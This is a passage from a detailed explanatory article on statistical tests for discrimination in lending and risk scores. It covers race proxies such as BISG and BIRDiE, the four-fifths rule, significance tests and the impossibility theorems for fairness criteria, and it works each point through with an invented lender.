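| True membership | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Likeliest group | 71% | 59% | 12 points |
| Weighting | 67.4% | 62.6% | 4.8 points |

Weighting spreads each approval over both groups according to surname, although people in group A received more than their share of approvals under each surname. Chen and colleagues proved that, in a large sample, the error in a group's weighted rate is

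−E[Cov(1{R = r}, Y | s, g)] / P(R = r).

The covariance measures how much approval still varies with race among people who share a surname and a place. In the example it is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.063, and dividing by group A's share of one half gives the 12.6 percentage points missing from its rate. So if a lender favours one group among otherwise indistinguishable people, weighting understates the favouritism.

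Both errors appear in real mortgage data. Chen and colleagues took about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012 that included self-reported race, and estimated race from the census tract alone, since the public data omit names. Assigning applicants a single race overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. The overstatement grew as the researchers required more certainty before assigning a label. At a threshold of 90%, they had to exclude 63% of the applicants, and the minority applicants who remained lived in heavily minority tracts, where approval rates were lower.

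### Bounds and a corrected estimate

One response is to report the full range of gaps consistent with the data. At most 300 of the 710 approvals under the first surname went to group B, so group A received between 410 and 700. Group A received between 0 and 300 of the approvals under the second surname. Its overall approval rate is therefore between 41% and 100%. The lender approved 1,300 people in all, so the gap is between 48 points in favour of B and 70 points in favour of A.

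Kallus and colleagues worked out the tightest possible bounds of this kind for several fairness measures. On mortgage data, with county and income as the clues to race, the bounds contained the true gap but were wide and included zero. Better clues gave more informative bounds in a study of 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose varies greatly between people. The clues were gene variants associated with both race and the right dose, and the bounds showed that a dosing algorithm was less likely to correctly recommend a high dose for Asian patients than for others.

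McCartan and colleagues get a single figure by adding an assumption: among people of the same race in the same place, surname makes no difference to the outcome. In the invented town, with a and b for the two groups' approval rates, this gives

0.7a + 0.3b = 0.71
0.3a + 0.7b = 0.59,

and the solution is a = 80% and b = 50%, the true rates. Their method, called BIRDiE, applies the same idea to thousands of surnames with a statistical model that keeps the results between 0% and 100%.

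A test of BIRDiE used a million North Carolina voters whose race was known. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to register as Democrats. Weighting voters by their estimated probability of belonging to each racial group gave a gap of 24.1 points, and assigning each voter to the most likely group gave 32.5. Two versions of BIRDiE gave 47.9 and 48.5. Assigning labels understated the gap this time, so a tester cannot assume that it always errs in the same direction.

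The correction is reliable only if its assumption holds. The same algebra gives approval rates of 175% and −75% when applied to the two neighbourhoods in the toy case as if they were surnames, because the outcome there depends on neighbourhood and not on race. Those rates are clearly impossible, but a failed assumption could also produce plausible rates that give no sign of the error. The assumption also fails if a lender reacts to names, or if surnames reveal national origins that are associated with different incomes. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) adapts the approach to lending and offers a surname-only version for cases where using geography causes bias, though its estimates are less precise.

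Weighting has one natural use in testing algorithms. If a model alone makes the decision, and the tester includes all of the model's inputs when estimating race, then race can affect the outcome only through those inputs and weighting is sound. This is hard to do for a credit model, because the tester would need to know how credit scores and debts are distributed within each racial group, and the census does not record them.

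### Do the errors make the method useless?

Proxies have long been criticized in lending for misclassifying minorities. The CFPB used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally, which settled for $98 million in 2013. A congressional committee later called such work "junk science". Part of the criticism was that the method exaggerated disparities.

Greenwald and colleagues found large errors, but in the other direction. In loan applications from 2017 to 2019, the approval gap between Black and other business owners was 2.3 percentage points using the researchers' photograph-based labels and 1.3 points using BISG, which understated the gap by 43%. Among borrowers in the pandemic loans who either reported being Black or were labeled Black by BISG, the label was right for 26%, wrong for 46%, and missing for the other 28%, who were Black. BISG therefore missed more than half of the Black borrowers.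 Black Americans are hard to identify by surname because they share so many surnames with White Americans. Of the ten most common surnames among Black Americans, only Jackson is held mostly by Black people (53%).

Those individual error rates somewhat overstate the problem. Greenwald and colleagues assigned labels at random in proportion to the probabilities, so someone with a 20% chance of being Black received the label one time in five. This method would mislabel many people even if the probabilities were perfect. On average, though, random labels give the same approval rates as weighting. The understated gap is what the theory predicts for a lender that approves Black applicants less often than others who look similar in the data.

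The best reply to the objection is that a tester can estimate a group's approval rate without labelling any individual correctly. In North Carolina, using census blocks instead of counties raised the share of voters whose race BISG classified correctly from 76.2% to 79.6%, but it barely improved the estimates of party registration. The choice of estimator mattered far more. Group estimates are not enough when a settlement requires payments to particular borrowers, because someone must then identify those borrowers.

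BISG tends to miss Black borrowers who are well educated or live in richer areas, and to classify people of other races as Black if they live in poorer, more heavily Black areas. A lender that knows its regulator uses BISG can therefore improve its figures by approving more people from those poorer areas, whatever their race. In a model that Greenwald and colleagues fitted to their data, a rule that equalised approval rates as measured by BISG left about a quarter of the true gap in place. This matters less for an internal test, since the lender has little reason to distort its own results.

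### Is inferring race itself intrusive?

Someone who leaves the race question blank may not want a company to fill it in for her. She may reject the category that an algorithm picks, and a file of inferred races could leak or be used for marketing. More accurate methods can be more intrusive, as when a lender matches a loan application to a photograph of the applicant's face instead of looking up her surname.

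Defenders can reply that a lender already has the name and address, so refusing to run the calculation hides nothing from a lender that wants to discriminate. It only prevents an honest one from finding out. A test also needs group totals rather than a race on each customer's file, so the testers can work apart from the people who make decisions and delete the individual probabilities afterwards. The 2026 small-business rule takes this approach to self-reported data, keeping what the National Law Review describes as a firewall between applicants' answers and those who decide on their loans. (European Union law sets its own conditions for using sensitive data in bias tests.)

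These safeguards address the concern about misuse better than they address the objection about consent. Asking people for their group membership, explaining why and letting them decline respects their wishes more than estimating it does, and usually produces better data. Estimation is therefore easiest to defend where the law forbids asking or too few people answer.

### Disability

None of these methods works for disability. Surnames do not indicate disability, and neighbourhoods are not segregated by it as they are by race, although rates vary somewhat from place to place. If surname and place carry no information about disability, BISG's formula gives everyone the same probability of being disabled, equal to the overall share of disabled people.

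Suppose 15% of the invented lender's 2,000 applicants are disabled. Each applicant then has a 15% probability of being disabled. Assigning each applicant to the most likely group classifies nobody as disabled. Weighting gives disabled and non-disabled applicants the same approval rate of 65%, and so shows no gap, even if the lender rejected every disabled applicant. The bounds are correct but uninformative, because the approval rate for disabled applicants could be anything from 0% to 100%. BIRDiE cannot help either, because its equations would be the same for every surname.

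The remaining ways to identify disabled people are to ask them or to link to other records. A hospital or health insurer has diagnoses and prescriptions, which are strong clues but also among the most private records a person has. A lender has neither, but could look for disability benefits among an applicant's sources of income. That would miss disabled people who live on their wages, and they may fare quite differently from those who receive benefits. Even a complete record would need to be divided by type of disability, because a blind applicant who cannot use an online form and an applicant whose illness interrupted her earnings face different barriers, and a single approval rate for both could hide either problem. With few people in each category volunteering the information, a lender may learn more by watching disabled people try to complete an application than by estimating a rate.

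## How large a gap is and whether it could be chance

Once a tester has asked or estimated which group each applicant belongs to, she can measure the gap between the groups' results. She then has to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter and whether it could easily have arisen by chance. She needs both judgments because a large gap among a few applicants may be due to chance, and a gap among hundreds of thousands may be real but too small to matter.

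### Measures of size

The invented lender approved 80% of group A and 50% of group B. The simplest measure of the gap is the difference, 30 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio divides one group's favourable-outcome rate by the comparison group's, which gives 50/80 = 0.625. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

The odds ratio divides one group's odds of denial by the other's, where the odds are the number of people denied for each person approved. The odds are 500/500 = 1 in group B and 200/800 = 0.25 in group A, so the odds ratio is 4. Members of group B are 2.5 times as likely to be denied (50% against 20%), but people often misread an odds ratio of 4 as "four times as likely".

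These measures can give very different impressions. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 98% of another, the adverse impact ratio is 0.99, which is close to parity, yet the second group is refused twice as often. The odds ratio avoids this problem because switching from denials to approvals only inverts it, for example from 4 to 1/4.

Scores and prices have no approval rate, so testers use the standardised mean difference:

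SMD = (mean of group B − mean of group A) / s,

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. If average credit scores are 700 in group A and 675 in group B, and s is 50, the SMD is −0.5. If average interest rates are 6.5% and 6.6%, and s is 0.5 points, it is 0.2. Both results are unfavourable to group B, despite the opposite signs. A common rule of thumb, from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, calls 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. But a tenth of a point on a $300,000 mortgage costs about $300 a year, so a tester should report the price gap in money too.

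### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the adverse impact ratio comes from American employment law. EEOC's *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures* explains that four federal agencies adopted common guidelines on hiring tests in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Under the same provision, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

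Agencies used the four-fifths rule to decide which employers to look at more closely. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to significance tests. A low ratio bears only on the first of the legal test's three steps. But the paper goes slightly too far in calling the ratio irrelevant to a court's finding, because judges cite it. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices described the four-fifths rule as no more than a rule of thumb.

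Fairness software uses the 80% threshold more broadly than the 1978 guidelines do. Watkins and colleagues trace confusion about the threshold to a 2015 computer science paper by Feldman and colleagues, which used "disparate impact" as the name of the ratio and compared groups with the majority instead of the group with the highest rate. Of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined, all but Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested an 80% threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applied it to false positive rates, which the guidelines don't mention.

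A lender that treats 0.8 as a target can reach it without helping anyone. If the invented lender cut approvals in group A from 800 to 625 and kept approvals in group B the same, its ratio would rise to 0.8. Dropping the two-year address rule would raise approvals in both groups, but the ratio would be 0.78, still below the target.

The result also depends on which stage of a decision the tester measures. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of White candidates. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence against a claim by the Black candidates whom the test had eliminated.

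The four-fifths rule is losing its official status. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional, mainly on the grounds that they encourage racial preferences and demand that employers validate tests, but it did not discuss the four-fifths rule itself. In July the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC then voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* on the human-resources news page TrustList. Under the EEOC's regulatory agenda, as the National Law Review reported in the summer, the change would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises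 employers to keep monitoring their results, since Title VII itself has not changed.

### Could it be chance?

Chance matters even when a lender has counted every application, because next year's applicants will be different people. A significance test treats this year's applicants as a sample of those the model will face, and estimates how often a gap at least this large would appear if the two groups' underlying approval rates were equal.

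For two approval rates, the usual method is the two-proportion z-test:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)].

Here p_A and p_B are the two groups' approval rates, n_A and n_B their numbers of applicants, and p the overall approval rate. The denominator is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce in the gap. For the invented lender, p is 0.65, so the denominator is √(0.65 × 0.35 × 0.002) = 0.0213, and z = 0.30/0.0213, or about 14. If the underlying rates were equal, z would be more than 2 from zero about 5% of the time and more than 3 from zero about 0.3% of the time, so a z of 14 rules out chance for practical purposes.

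| Approval rates | Applicants per group | Adverse impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 1,000 | 0.625 | 14 | 26 to 34 points |
| 80% and 50% | 10 | 0.625 | 1.4 | −10 to 70 points |
| 80% and 79% | 100,000 | 0.99 | 5.5 | 0.6 to 1.4 points |

The second row fails the four-fifths rule badly, but chance could easily produce a gap that large. The gap in the third row is only one percentage point and comfortably passes the rule, yet chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large with so many applicants. For a given gap, z grows with the square root of the number of applicants, so a large bank will find almost any gap significant and a small credit union almost none. The interval in the last column is more useful than z because it shows the range of gaps that fit the data.

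"Not significant" therefore does not mean "no gap". With ten applicants per group, the true gap could be 70 points.

### Two or three standard deviations

American courts took their guideline for statistical significance from two 1977 Supreme Court cases. One of them, *Castaneda v. Partida*, concerned a Texas county whose population was 79.1% Mexican American. Over 11 years, the county summoned 870 people for grand juries, but only 339 of them were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court said that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

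*Hazelwood School District v. United States* shows how much a measured gap can depend on the comparison population. A school district near St. Louis hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. If the relevant labour market included the city, where a much larger share of teachers were Black, the expected number was 62 and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. If it excluded the city, the expected number was 23 and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for a decision on which area to use.

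In lending, the natural comparison is between people who applied, but approval rates miss anyone the lender discouraged from applying.

Both 1977 cases concerned intentional discrimination, so significance tests would remain useful even under the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading of Title VII, which accepts statistics as evidence of intent. Lower courts later used the same guide for disparate impact. The guide doesn't settle whether the threshold is two or three standard deviations, and it doesn't measure how large a disparity is. A judge who used it alone would find the lender with rates of 80% and 79% more suspicious than the lender with ten applicants per group.

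### Which differences to hold constant

To separate a lender's decisions from differences between its applicants, testers commonly use a regression, a statistical model that estimates how a result varies with one factor while holding others constant. For approvals, a simple version is

log[P / (1 − P)] = α + βG + γX,

where P is the chance of approval, G is 1 for members of group B and 0 for group A, and X is a control variable such as debt. The quantity e^β is the odds ratio of approval between people in the two groups with the same X. Without any control, the loan example gives 1/4.

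Now suppose the invented lender approves 90% of applicants from the north of town and 40% from the south, regardless of group. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, the overall approval rates are 80% and 50%, as before. Controlling for neighbourhood removes the gap, so β is zero. The arithmetic would be the same if applicants were divided into low and high debt instead of north and south. Most people would accept debt as an explanation, but refusing loans by neighbourhood may be the discrimination the tester is looking for. American lenders have a long history of this practice, known as redlining. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) uses redlining to illustrate included-variable bias, in which an unjustified control hides discrimination.

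Leaving out a legitimate control, such as the cash reserves missing from Bhutta and colleagues' mortgage data, can make a lender look more discriminatory than it is (omitted-variable bias). Lenders therefore tend to ask for more controls and claimants for fewer. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a case about the pay of Black employees, the Supreme Court held that a regression need not include every measurable factor to count as evidence, though missing factors normally affect how persuasive it is.

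The lenders' position is hard to defend in full when decisions are automated. If a model never uses group membership, two applicants with identical inputs get identical decisions, so a regression that correctly controls for every input will find no gap, however much harm the inputs do. Such a regression can show whether staff overrode the model unequally, but it cannot test the model for disparate impact.

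As a compromise, the 2018 paper proposes controlling only for risk. This means using all the available information to estimate each applicant's risk, then comparing decisions between people with the same estimated risk. Neighbourhood would count only as far as it predicted repayment. If northern and southern applicants with similar finances repaid equally often, the gap would reappear. The paper adds a check on how far errors in the risk estimates could change the result, which matters in lending because risk scores are noisier for minority applicants. The method also requires agreement that predicting repayment is the right goal and that a factor is acceptable if it predicts repayment.

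### Judging decisions by their results

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which avoids the need to choose controls. It compares the groups' repayment rates among approved applicants only. The reasoning is that if a lender demands more of group B, the members it approves should be safer borrowers and repay more often than approved members of group A.

At the invented lender, 720 of 800 approved borrowers in group A repaid and 450 of 500 in group B, which is 90% in both groups. An outcome test would find nothing wrong. But suppose the lender accepts anyone in group A with at least a 75% chance of repaying and requires 85% from group B:

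- In group A it approves 600 people with a 95% chance and 200 with a 75% chance, and expects 570 + 150 = 720 to repay.
- In group B it approves 250 people with a 95% chance and 250 with an 85% chance, and expects 237.5 + 212.5 = 450 to repay.

The averages don't show the double standard. The test can also indicate bias where there is none. Suppose the lender applied the 75% bar to everyone, and the 500 approved members of group B were 200 people with a 95% chance of repaying and 300 with a 75% chance. Then 83% of them would repay, against 90% in group A, and the test would wrongly suggest that the lender favoured group B.

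Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination shows in how the lender treats people at the margin, the riskiest it is willing to accept, but the test averages over everyone it accepts. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, points out that this average depends on both the standard for acceptance and how qualifications are distributed within each group, which an auditor often cannot observe.

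Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, try to recover the margin with a "threshold test", a statistical model that jointly estimates each group's risk distribution and the standard applied to that group. Using 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that infra-marginality could make the ordinary outcome test misleading. Their results depend on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) combines the outcome test with a comparison of decision rates. It proves that, under a common assumption about risk in the two groups, at least one of the two tests must be right, so a tester can trust them when they agree. If a lender approves group B less often and its approved members repay more often, there is serious evidence of discrimination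 against group B. The combined test would be inconclusive for the invented lender, because its repayment rates are equal.

### Small and overlapping groups

Tests of one characteristic at a time can miss people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Suppose another lender receives 500 applications from each of four groups:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% approved | 80% approved | 65% |
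| Group B | 80% approved | 50% approved | 65% |
| Both groups | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Testing by group alone or by sex alone shows no gap. Yet women in group B have an adverse impact ratio of 0.625 compared with women in group A, and men in group A have the same ratio compared with men in group B. Lawyers and researchers call groups defined by a combination of traits intersectional, a term that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in 1989. One of her examples was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), in which a federal trial court refused to let Black women combine race and sex in one claim. A federal appeals court took the opposite view in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980).

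Dividing applicants more finely soon leaves too few in each group to detect any but large gaps. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would average 50 in each. With approval rates around 65%, a gap between two groups of 50 must be about 19 points for z to pass 1.96, the usual 5% cut-off. Running 40 such tests would also produce about two false alarms on average if no real gap existed. The standard correction, dividing the 5% by the number of tests, reduces false alarms but raises the required gap to about 31 points, so the tests miss more real gaps.

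The four-fifths rule is also erratic in small groups. If a lender approves eight of ten applicants in one group, approving seven of ten in another gives a ratio of 0.875, which passes, while approving six gives 0.75, which fails, so a single loan decision can change the result. The z-test is an approximation that works poorly with so few people. For eight approvals out of ten against five out of ten, it gives a 16% probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, while Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements directly, gives 35%.

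When a group is small, a tester can pool several years of decisions, provided the model has not changed much. She can also use a statistical model that estimates all the groups together and pulls the figures for small groups towards the overall pattern. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can understate a real gap that affects only one small group. If she inferred race instead of recording it, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow because they don't account for errors in the group labels. For a group of 20 people, reading the individual files may reveal more than these calculations.

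## Fairness criteria and why they cannot all be met

Even when a gap in approval rates is large and statistically certain, people may disagree about whether the model is unfair. The best-known such disagreement began in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that the score was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as White ones. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers added that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

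ProPublica and Northpointe had both read the COMPAS data correctly, but they measured different things. ProPublica checked how COMPAS had labelled defendants who did or did not reoffend, while Northpointe checked how often defendants with a given label reoffended. Within a year, researchers had proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot produce equal results for them on both measures.

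### Four criteria for decisions

The invented lender has the same problem. As before, a positive is an approval.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 90% | 75% |
| Equalised odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | 90% and 40% | 75% and 12.5% |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |

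The lender approved 720 of the 800 people in group A who would repay and 80 of the 200 who would not. In group B, it approved 450 of the 600 who would repay and 50 of the 400 who would not. These decisions meet predictive parity exactly but fail the other three criteria.

Demographic parity protects a group's access to loans, regardless of why the group was excluded. A tester can check it without knowing who would have repaid, which is useful when repayment records are missing or unreliable. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. A lender could select applicants carefully in group A and approve people at random in group B, and still pass if the approval rates matched. A lender that could foresee every repayment and approved only people who would repay would fail if a larger share of group A would repay.

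In medicine, demographic parity can harm both groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) estimates diabetes risk from a survey of about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans had the disease. If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To meet demographic parity by testing 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans at real risk would then miss a test, and some White Americans would have an unnecessary one.

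Equal opportunity gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in either group. Hardt and colleagues proposed it partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies it. But it does not restrict decisions about anyone else, so the lender could meet it by approving 540 of the 600 people in group B who would repay along with all 400 who would default, leaving those 400 with debts they cannot pay.

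Equalised odds closes that loophole by also requiring equal false positive rates. Formally, for people with the same true outcome y, the decision Ŷ must not depend on the group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Requiring equal error rates protects against a model that works well only for the majority. Yet the diabetes rule fails this criterion too. With the same 1.5% threshold for everyone, doctors would screen 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of White Americans without it, because a larger share of Asian Americans without diabetes have a risk above the threshold. A 2019 Idaho bill that did not pass would have required equal error rates from the risk scores used before trial.

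Under predictive parity, an approval is equally good evidence of repayment in both groups. But a model can meet this criterion and still miss far more people in one group than in the other. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) describes a hypothetical disease test for two peoples, the Greens and the Blues. A positive result is right about 75% of the time for each, but the test detects 91% of sick Greens and only 42% of sick Blues. A model can also meet the criterion while applying a double standard, because predictive parity makes the same comparison as the outcome test.

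### Calibration

Calibration applies the idea behind predictive parity to every value of a score R:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, group A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, group B), for every r.

Calibration protects people from a score that means different things for different groups. COMPAS, for example, is roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that in Broward County, women with a score of seven reoffended about 55% of the time and men with the same score about 65%. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five, so a judge who applies one cut-off to everybody holds women to a stricter standard.

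A calibrated score can still be discriminatory. In an earlier version of the same paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If both groups repay at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated, but the bank can still use it for redlining. A developer can produce the same result by carelessly leaving out important inputs.

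### Criteria for individuals

All the criteria so far compare group averages, so they offer no promise to any one applicant. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed instead that a model treat similar individuals similarly. Someone first has to define a distance d(x, y) between any two applicants, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If M(x) is the chance that the lender approves applicant x, the criterion requires

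|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. This limit protects people from arbitrary distinctions, such as those a lender makes when it fills a quota with the wrong members of a group. It also rules out the sharp cut-offs that lenders normally use, which can give applicants with scores of 659 and 661 approval chances of 0% and 100%.

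Dwork and colleagues call choosing the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might set it in public. If the regulator chose credit scores as the measure, every fault in those scores would carry over to the criterion. The criterion also accepts some useless rules. A lender that used a lottery to give every applicant the same 65% chance of a loan would pass under any distance, though it would refuse about a third of its safest applicants.

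*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) defines a decision as fair if the applicant would have received the same one had she belonged to another group. The comparison also changes whatever would have been different as a result, such as her schooling and therefore her test scores. The criterion thus protects people from disadvantages they carry into the application, which deleting race from the data does not. But to apply it, a developer needs a causal model of how race affects people's lives, and researchers dispute what it means to change someone's race while holding the rest of the person fixed.

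Taken strictly, counterfactual fairness can also require treating good and bad applicants alike. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a college that satisfies it must admit everyone with the same probability. Suppose an applicant is of the kind with the best chance of admission. Her chance must equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group. Since none of them can have a better chance than she does, the average can equal hers only if they all have the same chance as her. If she might have had any test score, the college must give everyone in the other group that chance, whatever their scores. The same reasoning then applies to the rest of her own group.

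### Why predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the conflict over COMPAS follows from how the rates are defined. A group's base rate, p, is here the share who would repay. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay.

Among n applicants, np would repay, and the lender approves TPR × np of them. The other n(1 − p) would default, and the lender approves FPR × n(1 − p) of those. Dividing approved defaulters by approved repayers gives

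[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

The invented lender's figures fit:

- Group A: (0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9) × 0.9 = 0.4, or 40%.
- Group B: (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) × 0.75 = 0.125, or 12.5%.

The lender can change three of the four quantities by changing its model or threshold, but it cannot change p, the share of applicants who would repay. Because p/(1 − p) is 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B, the false positive rates must differ if PPV and TPR are the same in both groups. Suppose the lender raised group B's TPR to 90% and kept its PPV at 90%. Group B's false positive rate would be 1.5 × (0.1/0.9) × 0.9 = 15%, compared with 40% in group A.

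If the lender gave group B the same error rates as group A, it would approve 90% of the 600 people who would repay (540) and 40% of the 400 who would not (160). Of these 700 borrowers, 77% would repay, compared with 90% in group A, so predictive parity fails. A lender that approves anyone can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity only by approving nobody who would default. PPV is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

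In COMPAS, a positive is a high-risk label. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from ProPublica's data and found that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. (The data include only offences that came to official attention.) These base rates give p/(1 − p) values of 1.04 and 0.64, so even with identical PPVs and true positive rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a higher cut-off for "high risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics said was too low.

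### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, the share with the outcome equals that score in each group. This is a strong form of calibration, in which 70% of people with a score of 70% repay.
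- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

Under the theorem, a score can meet all three criteria only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. This limit applies to any method of scoring, including human judgement.

A short argument shows why. If a score is calibrated in this strong sense, a group's average score equals its base rate, an observation that *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) calls the essential intuition. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y that of people who would default, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, or

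y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p).

The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side changes with the base rate. When the base rates differ, the criteria can all be met only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Suppose the invented lender's score assigns 800 people in group A a 90% chance of repaying and 200 a 40% chance. In group B, it assigns 500 people a 90% chance and 500 a 30% chance. The score is calibrated, and approving everyone with a 90% chance produces the figures in the table. But people who would repay have an average score of 85% in group A and 75% in group B. For people who would default, the averages are 60% and 37.5%.

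When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but it does not do so automatically. A lender could always meet them by giving everyone the same score, though this would not help it distinguish between applicants.

The theorem concerns average scores, and the constraint on yes-or-no decisions is slightly looser. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* points out that a calibrated score can produce equal error rates at a particular threshold. If the lender's score instead gave 700 people in group B a 77% chance and the other 300 a 20% chance, a 60% threshold for everyone would give group B the same error rates as group A. Predictive parity would still fail, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

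### How close a lender can come

Exact equality is rare, and few people would call a lender unfair over a gap of one percentage point. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that many models can satisfy several criteria together if the criteria are relaxed slightly. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets in which the impossibility results often overstated the practical trade-offs. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, built a method that adjusts a finished model's outputs to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at once. In their experiments, it improved all three with little loss of performance.

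These findings are compatible with the approximate version of the theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues also proved, although they seem to contradict it. In that version, a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or the predictions are nearly perfect. Both results can hold because the conclusion depends on how large a deviation still counts as "nearly".

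Suppose group B's base rate were 75% instead of 60%, and the lender approved 675 of the 750 people who would repay and 92 of the 250 who would not. The groups would then compare as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 76.7% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 36.8% |
| Repaid among approved | 90% | 88% |

Every gap is below four points. But with group B's actual base rate of 60% and group A's results unchanged, the identity implies that at least one of the last three gaps must be about 8 points, however good the model is. Before anyone trains a model, a tester can therefore work out from the base rates how much conflict to expect.

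Another approach is to weaken a criterion rather than tolerate a gap. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines Spanning, a weaker form of calibration that is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

### Which criteria does fairness require?

Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that almost any risk score is open to natural criticisms of bias. This is a dilemma only if fairness requires meeting every criterion.

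Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that almost none of them is. He imagines people who each receive a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and who then go at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Nobody could make better predictions from the labels, and the algorithm ignores the rooms. Suppose the coins fall like this:

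| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Right when predicting heads | 75% | 60% |

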